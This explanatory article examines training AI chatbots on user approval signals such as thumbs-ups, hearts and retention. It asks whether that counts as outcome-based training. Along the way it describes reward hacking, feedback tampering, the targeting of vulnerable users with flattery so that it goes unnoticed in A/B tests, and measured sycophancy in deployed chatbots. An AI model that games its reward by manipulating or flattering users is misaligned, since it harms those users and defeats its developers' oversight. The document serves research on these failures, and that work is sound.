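# Training AI on user approval as a step toward rewarding real-world outcomes

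## How user reactions become a training reward

User approval training is a method of improving AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in which part of the training signal comes from their users. The signal may be deliberate, such as a thumbs-up or a heart on an answer, or implied, such as keeping an edit the model suggested or returning to the chatbot the next day. OpenAI and Meta have both published accounts of using it. Some people who think about AI safety see the practice as an early and fairly mild form of training AI on measured real-world results, and so a chance to learn what goes wrong before the stakes rise. Others answer that a thumbs-up is still an opinion about a piece of text. Still others expect training on real results to correct the faults that opinions introduce.

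### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it toward actions that score higher. Engineers call the system the *policy*, because it amounts to a rule for choosing what to do, and they call the score the *reward*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. After many rounds of training, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

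With a language model, the action is a whole answer. Scoring it is hard because nobody can write a formula that separates good advice from bad. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which answers they prefer and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of people.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who helped to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. The standard formula for this step gives every answer a number *r* and puts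 the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these odds match the choices people made. Finally, the policy wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, and training shifted it toward high-scoring answers while penalizing it for drifting too far from its starting model. Lambert notes that without a restraint like this, training can end in repetition or nonsense that scores well.

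Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to any broader notion of human values.

A thermostat's choice changes the temperature that its next choice depends on. Standard RLHF usually has no such link between choices, because each episode is one prompt and one answer. The reward model scores the answer, the episode ends, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. The *horizon*, meaning how far into the future a consequence can lie and still affect the reward for an action, is a single step, so what a reader later does with the answer doesn't affect its score.

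*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good, and that people can judge only what they see. It cites an attempt to train a robot hand to grasp an object, in which the raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference.

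Approval is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this problem *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward in a way the designers did not want. In the typical case Lambert describes, real quality rises with the proxy for a while, then falls as the proxy keeps rising.

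### From a tap to a reward

A product with millions of users gathers opinions without hiring anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned such opinions into a reward, and shows how many decisions it takes to get from a user's tap on a screen to a change in a model.

The team chose hearts as its signal over candidates such as thumbs, the tone of the user's next message, whether the conversation continued, and whether the user came back the next day. Hearts were plentiful enough, easy to read as positive, and correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, among other things, but this is still a correlation, and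 people who already like a product may both tap hearts and return. The team therefore used hearts as a proxy for satisfaction partly because they were linked to retention, which is itself a proxy.

The team then trained a classifier, a model that predicts a yes-or-no label. It uses the recent conversation and the chatbot's answer to estimate the probability that the user will give the answer a heart, and that probability serves as the reward. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so the team assembled a million examples in which the share with hearts was raised to 10%. At the original rate, that implies drawing on roughly 100 million messages. These labels are cruder than those of RLHF, in which paid raters compare answers to the same question, because users give a heart to a single answer without comparing it to another. A missing heart is even less informative,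 since about 999 in 1,000 answers don't get one and many of those must have been fine.

A developer can also skip the classifier and train the policy directly on the labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. Training raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones, measured against the starting model and a baseline. The two labels have separate weights, so a shortage of one does less harm. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat a leading method that learns from paired comparisons, even when the team made its training data by splitting each pair into two separate labels. This makes thumbs data more attractive, because single ratings cost less to collect and are far more abundant than comparisons.

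Developers usually combine the user signal with other rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness, as judged by paid raters, a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts either 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The policy wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the relevant reward model picked the best, and training moved the policy toward it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's rewards are meant to capture, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and explains that the relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Thumbs data was one of the additions in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

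Then the developer tests the candidate model. Meta also used its heart classifier for this step. Across ten earlier model versions, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real heart rate, which was good enough to screen out a bad release in advance. The developer then runs a live A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Each version in Meta's test answered at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts per version, so a difference of less than roughly 9% could be chance. The real threshold may be higher, because this figure treats every prompt as independent and one user may send dozens.

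OpenAI runs automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks, then a small A/B test in which it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. User reactions can therefore shape a model both as a training reward and as a reason to release it. A company that never trained on thumbs-ups but considered them when deciding what to release would still, over many releases, select for models that get them.

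The cycle starts again after release. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. One reason to repeat the cycle is that training works best on *on-policy data*, meaning data that the current version of the model produced. A reward model trained on an old model's outputs may score a new model's outputs inaccurately. Ouyang and colleagues described the same loop with contractors. When users replace the contractors, the feedback comes from people whose work, moods and plans the previous version has been influencing.

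### Process and outcome

Such training falls somewhere between rewarding good methods and rewarding good results, a distinction the research organisation Ought drew in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Process-based systems break a task into steps that people can understand and are supervised on those steps. Outcome-based systems are supervised on the final result, and training adjusts everything inside them to improve it. The James Webb Space Telescope illustrates confidence in a process. Astronomers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to judge from.

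Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between purely outcome-based and purely process-based. A search engine is outcome-based if its designers train it to retrieve documents that users rate highly. It is process-based if they split the question "is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a component for each. An engine in between would keep those components but set a few of the weights that combine them using user ratings. A question-answering system in between would search, extract and summarise in a fixed order, but learn which search queries to use from people's ratings of the final answers.

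Ought's third example is a business adviser. Training on outcomes would teach it which trades, product launches and hires had turned out well. If it were trained on process instead, it would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who examines them with AI tools. An intermediate version would use predicted long-term figures to choose among decisions that look about equally good beforehand.

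By the standard of the search-engine example, optimising for users' ratings already counts as outcome-based. In the business example, the distinction is between foresight and hindsight. By that standard, a thumbs-up given on reading looks more like the supervisor's advance approval, since nobody has yet acted on the answer. Much of the disagreement over user approval comes from this ambiguity. The narrower usage avoids it by defining *outcome-based training* as rewarding measured results, whatever steps led to them, and *process-based training* as rewarding steps that a supervisor judges sound before the results are known. User ratings fit neither definition neatly, because the user judges before the results are known but judges a finished answer rather than the steps behind it.

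### Five places a reward can come from

A finer scale helps. In order of distance from the text, a reward can come from five places:

1. A paid rater reads the answer and judges it.
2. The user rates the answer on reading it.
3. The product records what the user does next.
4. The user reports, later, how things went.
5. Someone measures the result itself.

Recorded behaviour provides the widest range of signals. Lambert mentions users who ask for a new answer, close the tab or reply angrily. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes earlier projects that used the length of users' replies, or classifiers that sort their messages by attitude. The maker of the code editor Cursor trains on whether programmers keep the edits Cursor suggests.

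The user's next message can even serve as the training signal without a separate reward model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) run a model over an answer twice, with and without the user's reply added to the prompt. Training reinforces the words that the reply makes more probable and discourages those it makes less probable. If someone asks for a bare yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the method discourages the extra words. Training on 14,000 logged conversations raised one model's score from 49.3 to 51.9 on a standard test of answer quality, a modest gain from data that companies mostly throw away. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) don't need a real reply because they score an answer by how probable certain follow-up remarks would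 be after it. On a dozen benchmarks, this method matched strong reward models built from large sets of human or GPT-4 labels.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a raise. The chatbot says the user is clearly underpaid, provides a confident script, and advises asking for a 20% raise tomorrow and threatening to leave if the manager refuses. The example and its scores are invented but plausible.

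| Source of the reward | When | What it captures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Before release | Clear and usable, but ignores the firm's budget and the risk of an ultimatum | 3 of 5 |
| User's rating | On reading | Encouraged, likes the script, taps thumbs-up | 1 of 1 |
| Recorded behaviour | Next day | Copies the script, then returns to the chatbot because the meeting went badly | 1 of 1 |
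| User's report | A week later | Proud of having spoken up; the manager is "thinking about it" | 4 of 5 |
| Measured result | Six months later | Salary unchanged | 0 of 1 |

Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so the ultimatum has to be compared with an alternative. Suppose a duller answer advises collecting evidence, waiting for the budget round and asking for 6%. The rater gives it 5. The user leaves without reacting and does not come back, but six months later has the 6%. The ultimatum wins on user ratings and recorded behaviour but loses on the rater's score and the measured result. A signal further from the text is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth, since here the paid rater, who works most directly from the text, favours the answer that led to the better salary. A sloppier rater or a softer manager would reverse the scores. Users and raters do disagree in practice,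 and Han and colleagues found that their heart classifier sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

The return visit counts as a success for the product, even though it happened because the advice failed. The salary figure leaves out the manager's lost goodwill, and a hiring freeze could have produced the same figure of zero after excellent advice. Outside causes like the freeze accumulate over time, which is one reason Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than a heart reaction.

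The sources also differ in what a policy could change to score higher. It can raise a paid rater's score only by changing what the rater reads. A reward based on next-day returns depends on what the user does, and one based on salary depends on the employer as well. Companies that train on user ratings and recorded behaviour have moved partway down the list of sources. Is that a step toward training on measured results in a way that matters for safety?

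## The case that rewarding user approval is a step toward rewarding outcomes

"A step toward" can mean a resemblance or a direction of travel. User approval training may already resemble outcome-based training, because the reward depends partly on what an answer does to its reader. It may also lead there, if companies that begin with thumbs-ups go on to reward retention, sales or finished work. Either claim could be true without the other. The strongest case makes both, and since no single text seems to state it in full, it takes several authors to put it together:

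1. **The reward comes after the text has acted on a person.** The user reads the answer, forms beliefs and feelings, does something, and so produces the signal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build their mathematics on this picture. It is an observation.
2. **Optimisation favours anything that raises the signal, including changes to the person.** Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this, and so do Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. It is a theorem, though only under conditions that real training may not meet.
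3. **When a reaction proves a poor proxy, developers turn to a later one.** Nobody seems to defend this as a general rule, but Meta's researchers and OpenAI have both published plans that fit it. It is a forecast.
4. **Commerce pushes the same way, because user data is free and the metrics track revenue.** Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, make this point. It is an observation about incentives, and a forecast about how far they will carry companies.
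5. **Outcome optimisation is an attractor, which developers find hard to leave once they adopt it.** This is Ought's claim, and it is a forecast.

If all five premises hold, user approval training is an early, mild case of outcome-based training, and stronger cases will probably follow. The premises about readers support the first conclusion, and those about companies support the second.

Williams and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They start from the commercial appeal of user feedback and argue that any system trained on a signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal. They expect this problem to extend beyond user ratings, because every kind of feedback can be gamed to some degree. They also expect similar commercial forces to shape chatbots and recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video and social media sites.

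### Two reward functions

Call the prompt *x* and the answer *y*. The claim that approval resembles an outcome is a claim about which of these two functions describes a user's reaction:

| | Text alone | Text, user and later events |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | *R* = *f*(*x*, *y*) | *R* = *g*(*x*, *y*, *u*, *e*) |
| Extra terms | None | *u*: the user's beliefs, feelings and preferences after reading; *e*: what happens next |
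| Example | A program checks that a summary has fewer than 100 words | A user rates career advice after trying it on a manager |
| How a policy can score higher | Write text that better meets a fixed standard | Do that, or write text that changes *u* or *e* |

In the right-hand column, the answer affects the reward directly and also indirectly, through *u* and *e*, which it helps to cause. Carroll and colleagues call *u* the person's cognitive state, and define it as anything that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does. Two people, or one person on different days, can therefore give the same answer different scores.

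Paid raters have beliefs and feelings too, so ordinary RLHF doesn't fit neatly in the left-hand column either. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters judge an answer after reading it, when they may already have been swayed by its flattery, its authoritative tone or its omission of something they needed to know. Moving from raters to users is therefore a change of degree. For example, a user who wants advice about asking for a raise has to face a manager afterwards and has hopes that the answer can encourage or disappoint, while a rater reading the same advice does not.

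A thumbs-up given as soon as the user reads the response still contains almost nothing of *e*. For this kind of signal, the argument can show only that the reward depends on the text and the user. Showing that it also depends on events in the world requires a later signal, such as a rating given after the meeting.

There is a further complication, because the policy often trains against a reward model that never sees the user at all. Han and colleagues, the Meta team that trained on heart reactions, write their signal as a function of the conversation and the answer only. In the notation above, fitting a classifier to hearts replaces *g* with its average:

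*f*(*x*, *y*) = the average of *g*(*x*, *y*, *u*, *e*) over users who had that conversation and got that answer

The terms *u* and *e* disappear from the left side, but they still affect the score. If a certain kind of answer reliably puts people in a good mood, and people in a good mood tap hearts, that kind of answer has a high average. Averaging removes only what the conversation doesn't reveal about a particular user. Meta's classifier takes up to ten turns of the conversation as input, which can reveal a good deal.

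### When changing the person pays

Even if user reactions count as real-world outcomes, that alone doesn't show that training will push a policy to try to influence its users. Showing this requires an argument about incentives, and the most careful one comes from research on systems that interfere with their own rewards.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) attribute the danger to the system acting in the same environment that computes its reward. Their example is a small grid on which a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the system visits the user's square, the user corrects the error. Two other squares are switches that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. The system that earns the most reward sets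 both switches to +1 and collects everything, so the user gets rocks as well as diamonds.

When a chatbot is trained on user approval, the person who wants help also controls the reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term *feedback tampering* for influencing the users who train a learned reward model. *Feedback gaming* is a broader term for any reward hacking that works by influencing or misleading the person who gives the feedback. A system can do either without understanding what it is doing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already shape their users' emotions to collect more likes, and such algorithms presumably have no theory of emotion.

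*Agent Incentives* generalises the point with diagrams in which arrows represent causes. In one, a recommender picks posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect clicks. We can test whether the recommender could gain by changing opinions by keeping the posts the same and imagining that the user held the opinions that *different* posts would have produced. If the number of clicks changes, the recommender can gain by influencing opinions as well as by choosing posts the user likes. The designers wanted the recommender to adapt to its users' interests, not to polarise users so that their clicks became easier to predict, but both can produce clicks.

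Under the theorem, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. If such a path exists, at least one choice of numbers that fits the diagram creates the incentive. A word-count reward has no path through the reader, so it can't create an incentive to influence the reader. With a thumbs-up reward, a path runs from the answer through the user's feelings to the tap.

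But a path in the diagram only makes an incentive possible. Everitt and colleagues stress in their work on tampering that such a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, so their central claim is only that a standard system "may" gain by tampering. Whether it does depends on how strongly users' moods and beliefs affect their ratings, which experiments would have to measure. The analysis also assumes that the system keeps learning while in use, whereas chatbot developers usually collect data first and train afterwards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form, but they do not prove this.

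Carroll and colleagues go further and give conditions under which the incentive must exist. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The total score is zero after two theories and positive from the third onward. Their general theorem covers a person with two possible states, where the AI can cause an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average score after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will cause the change.

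The "long enough horizon" matters because, with the single-step horizon of standard RLHF, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist brings a reward of −100 and no later reward to offset it. Carroll and colleagues reply that manipulation can be rewarded even within a single step, for two reasons. First, some influence works instantly, as clickbait does. Second, if the score comes from the person as they are at the end, as it arguably does when somebody rates an answer after reading it, then Bob rates the exposure after it has already influenced him.

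The clickbait case also suggests that moving toward outcomes does not make everything worse. Clickbait gains one click but loses the user's trust, and a reward measured over a longer horizon would include that loss. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes the incentive for some kinds of influence but creates it for others, such as slowly cultivating a taste in the user. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to eliminate the incentive to influence users.

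These results describe optimal policies, so they don't show that a particular trained model intends to manipulate anyone. Training may stop well short of the optimum or never find the manipulative strategy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives, which concern whether the best policies would gain from control over something, from intentions, which concern why a system chose its policy. The argument about user approval depends only on the incentive, since a chatbot whose training accidentally led it to manipulate people would do the same damage as one that intended to.

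The incentive also depends on how developers set up the reward. In one design that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the system pursues whatever reward people would have set if they had been dealing with a fixed, harmless policy all along. Under the paper's assumptions, the system then has no incentive to tamper by changing people's minds, only an incentive to get better information. Rewarding a policy for a thumbs-up on its own answer is close to the opposite design. Carroll and colleagues found no clean fix when they compared eight ways of deciding which version of a changing person an AI should serve. Each either still rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that, in many situations, it permits only doing nothing.

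### How two per cent of users can steer a policy

The theorems don't establish how much exploitable feedback is enough to matter. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why training may not produce honesty even if most users reward it.

Suppose 98% of users upvote honest advice with probability 0.6 and flattery with probability 0.1. The remaining 2% are vulnerable, and they upvote honest advice with probability 0.2 and flattery with probability 0.9.

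| Policy | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.592 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.606 |

The first average is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.2, and the others are calculated the same way. Flattering everyone scores very badly on the company's own metric, so the majority's good sense protects the majority, but it doesn't protect the minority. The gain from targeting the minority is 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.014, regardless of how the other 98% vote.

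Training therefore favours targeting vulnerable users if the policy can identify them, even roughly. Flattering a vulnerable user raises the reward by 0.7 and flattering anyone else lowers it by 0.5, so flattery raises the expected reward whenever more than about 42% of the users who give a certain cue are vulnerable. Only 2% of all users are vulnerable, but the share could well exceed 42% among users who write that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. Williams and colleagues observed this kind of targeting in an experiment where 2% of simulated users were vulnerable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which learns individual preferences also learns which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each person, so personalisation, one of the selling points of user feedback, also supplies the cues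 for targeting.

The company would have trouble noticing. Average approval rises 2.4%, from 0.592 to 0.606. A gain of that size would have been indistinguishable from noise in Meta's live test, and in a larger test it would look like a modest success. Breaking the results down by type of user wouldn't help much either. Approval is 0.9 among the flattered 2% and 0.6 among everyone else, so by this metric the product serves the flattered users best.

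The calculation shows that *u* belongs in the reward function, but it supports the "outcomes" half of the argument less than it may seem to, because nobody's mind changes in it. The 2% liked flattery from the start, and a policy could learn to exploit them from ratings given as soon as they read an answer.

Suppose also that being flattered once turns an ordinary user into one who likes flattery. Honesty gets 0.6 approval per exchange, while flattery gets 0.1 the first time and 0.9 after that. Honesty still leads after two exchanges, by 1.2 to 1.0, but flattery leads after three, by 1.9 to 1.8, just as Bob's third conspiracy theory put the system ahead. A policy trained on single answers would not flatter the 98%, but one trained on total approval over a week of conversations would be rewarded for converting them.

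### From reactions to later signals

If companies keep rewarding only taps on single answers, much of what the theorems describe will not happen. The argument therefore depends on the prediction that disappointment with early signals will make companies move toward later ones.

Some evidence supports this view. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness instead of asking only whether users liked an answer in the moment. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) mentions whether people leave having done what they came for, and whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Han and colleagues, who encountered reward hacking when they used heart reactions as a reward, list retention and trust among the signals they would like to explore next. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube had earlier tried optimizing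 recommendations over longer horizons, partly to get away from clickbait.

OpenAI's announcement is about measuring return visits, though, and doesn't say that they became a training reward. Using return visits to decide which models to release would also favor models that users return to, but choosing among a few finished models optimizes for a metric far less than training does.

The same evidence fits at least as well with the view that developers with a bad proxy add more signals of every kind, rather than moving to a later one. OpenAI added a later signal but also went back to experts. In the announcement where it praises return visits, it also reports working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on custom rubrics for judging conversations, which is a move toward expert judgment of text. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only where the separate helpfulness score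 is already high.

Commercial incentives may decide whether companies train AI on user approval. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback is free to the company, and that training for satisfaction or engagement fits its commercial interests. OpenAI itself reasons that people will want to subscribe long term if ChatGPT helps them.

Reporting from inside OpenAI suggests how strong the incentive to train on user approval can be. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a memo, sent about seven months after the GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the article, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of the problem and could now enjoy the benefit. A person who had worked on the model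 called the effect on daily active users a "wow" bump.

That supports the premise that commercial incentives favour training on user reactions, which is probably the best-evidenced step in the argument about direction. It doesn't show that they favour training on the outcomes that matter to users. A company gains when people return and renew their subscriptions, and it can see both in its own records. It can't easily see whether someone who asked for advice about a raise had a higher salary six months later, and it earns nothing extra if they did. Commercial pressure on a consumer chatbot might therefore lead its developer to train on recorded behaviour and go no further. A business that pays for completed work would create a stronger incentive to train on outcomes, since it has both a reason and the means to check the result.

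Training that stopped at rewarding recorded behaviour would still be worrying. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* describes systems that gradually shift what users want in commercially valuable directions, so that the product satisfies preferences it helped to create. Rewarding retention would encourage this, because retention accumulates over months and changes in what users want last.

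### Whether a company could turn back

Ought argued in 2022 that developers would find it hard to stop training on results, even if it went badly. When developers adjust all the parts of a process-based system together to raise a single overall measure, the system nearly always improves by that measure, but the parts drift from their original jobs until nobody can interpret one on its own. To return to an understandable version, developers would have to rebuild it and accept a worse score in the meantime. Ought pointed to computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end had displaced carefully structured ones.

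Ought thought that process-based systems could also last. A system might include a component that reviews every proposed change and rejects any that would blur the division of labour, even if the change improves results. A reader of Ought's post replied that maintainers would have little reason to install such a component, given the pressure to optimise for results. The same reader thought that modular systems might survive because they are cheaper. A general vision component can be trained once and used in a thousand different robots, while a network trained end to end for one robot arm has to recover its cost from that arm alone.

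Ought considered it an open question whether process-based or outcome-based training would prevail. It expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to process-based training for the most important uses, provided someone had developed the methods by then. Ought argued that each approach is hard for developers to abandon to some degree, but not that switching is impossible.

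OpenAI's record supports both sides. It quickly withdrew the GPT-4o update, which suggests that a particular model is easy to give up, but it kept training on user signals. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to comparisons in which ChatGPT showed users two answers and recorded which they preferred, millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these signals had shown little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the model was still very popular. Engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

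Ought's mechanism doesn't really explain that persistence. A language model is a single network trained end to end whether its reward comes from paid raters or from hearts, so switching to hearts doesn't make it any harder to interpret than RLHF had already made it. An engineer at Meta could also set the weight on hearts back to zero in the next training run, but a company keeps rewarding hearts because of how stopping would affect its number of daily users.

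## The case that user approval is still a judgment of text

A sceptic can deny that training on thumbs-ups resembles training on results, even while accepting that companies want ever more user data and that users' moods affect their ratings. The sceptic cares about what a policy's score depends on during training, and in most pipelines that is text.

### A fixed reward model

During reinforcement learning, a reward model usually scores the policy's answers and nobody reads them. The reward model may have learned from real reactions, as Meta's did from hearts, but it stays the same until the developer trains a new one. Training directly on stored thumbs-up labels has the same limit, because users gave those labels before training began.

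Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for where this process leads. If training seeks high scores while penalising drift from the starting model, the ideal policy gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*y* | *x*) × e^(β × *r*(*x*, *y*))

Here *p* is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, *r* is the score, and β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan. The starting model praises it 10% of the time and criticises it otherwise, and praise scores one point higher than criticism. With β at 1, praise rises to 23% of answers, and with β at 3 it reaches 69%. A model that never praised weak plans would not start praising them, because the formula would multiply a probability of zero.

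The formula does not include what the user does next. If the plan bankrupts the user in one world and makes them a fortune in another, the prompt and the answer are still the same, so the score and the training adjustment are too. Within a round of training, no change in the world can raise the score. The incentive theorem of Everitt and colleagues supports this conclusion, since no causal path runs from the answer through the user to the reward. The policy can learn to write the kind of answer that put earlier users in a good mood, but the next reader's anger would not lower its score.

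### How the loop closes between rounds

However, the reward model stays fixed only until the next round. A released policy can change its users, and the developer then fits a new reward model to their new reactions, so the policy's effects on people eventually influence the reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied loops of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender alters what its readers want. Such a change can be desirable. For example, a working collision alarm also changes the data on collisions. The researchers asked when a learning system would start to exploit the change to improve its score.

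One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's score by a full point, so constant defection averages −0.5 per step and constant cooperation averages 0. The team set the agent's horizon to a single step, which should make it defect, and under ordinary training it did. They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many copies of the agent side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many agents now cooperated, even though the reward function had not changed. Copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores by the time the outer loop compared them, so the loop kept them. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it stands for investing in a change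 to future conditions, which the designers wanted to rule out.

Even without the outer loop, a single-step horizon was not a complete safeguard. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a common method, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This happened because its past and present moves tended to match, so Q-learning credited the present move with the benefits of the past one.

The team also simulated a news site. Putting an article at the top always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked what they saw. When the outer loop chose among 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The rules of the simulation guaranteed some drift, so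 the experiment shows only how the outer loop changed that drift. The loop increased drift among recommenders with an accuracy above 60% and reduced it among those below that level.

Suppose one version of a chatbot flatters users and gives them a taste for flattery. After retraining, the next reward model will score flattery higher, and the next version will flatter more. Repeated retraining could greatly increase the flattery, and would do so sooner in a product that retrains on live reactions, as Cursor does. Yet no version is rewarded for having changed its users. Selecting among versions can reward this. If a company runs several versions for weeks and keeps the one with the happiest users, a version can win because it has cultivated a taste for its own style.

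Only selection among models rewards influence over people as the outer loop did, and companies still do little of it. OpenAI chooses among a few finished models every few months, whereas selection in the news site simulation was among 20 recommenders every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions. This removed most of the effect in the simple tests but didn't work well on the news site. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to move users between versions during a test, which may not be dependable either.

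### Seconds after reading

The sceptic also argues that users can rate advice before they know whether it works. A user who asks how to get a raise can rate the script tonight but won't meet the manager until tomorrow. The reward also usually covers a single answer, or perhaps a couple, so flattery earns nothing for making a user easier to please ten messages later. This blocks the slow conversion of ordinary users described earlier.

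A rating that a user gives on reading a response is better described as a forecast of its consequences than as a measurement of them. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by one of the method's early developers, describes the basic strategy as having people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. The post also warns that evaluating consequences is hard, and that simple versions of the strategy may fail for that reason. A policy that exploits bad forecasts can raise its ratings by changing what a reader expects, without changing what happens.

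The strength of this argument depends on what people use the product for. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it before clicking thumbs-up, so the rating is something like a test result. The same button also collects opinions about prose, and a reward model that learns from both kinds of rating will mix them.

Some consequences also arrive within seconds. If the worry is that AI will mislead people, the harm begins when the reader believes a false answer, before giving it a thumbs-up. The timing argument is therefore much stronger against predictions about salaries, sales or elections than against predictions about beliefs.

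### Paid raters produce sycophancy too

Sycophancy was common in chatbots trained on the judgments of paid raters, who have no stake in the advice and judge only the text. If the faults of user approval came from a move toward outcomes, training on these ratings should have largely avoided them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots commented more favourably on an argument if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user doubted them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

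The team then looked for a cause in the ratings. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and checked which features predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

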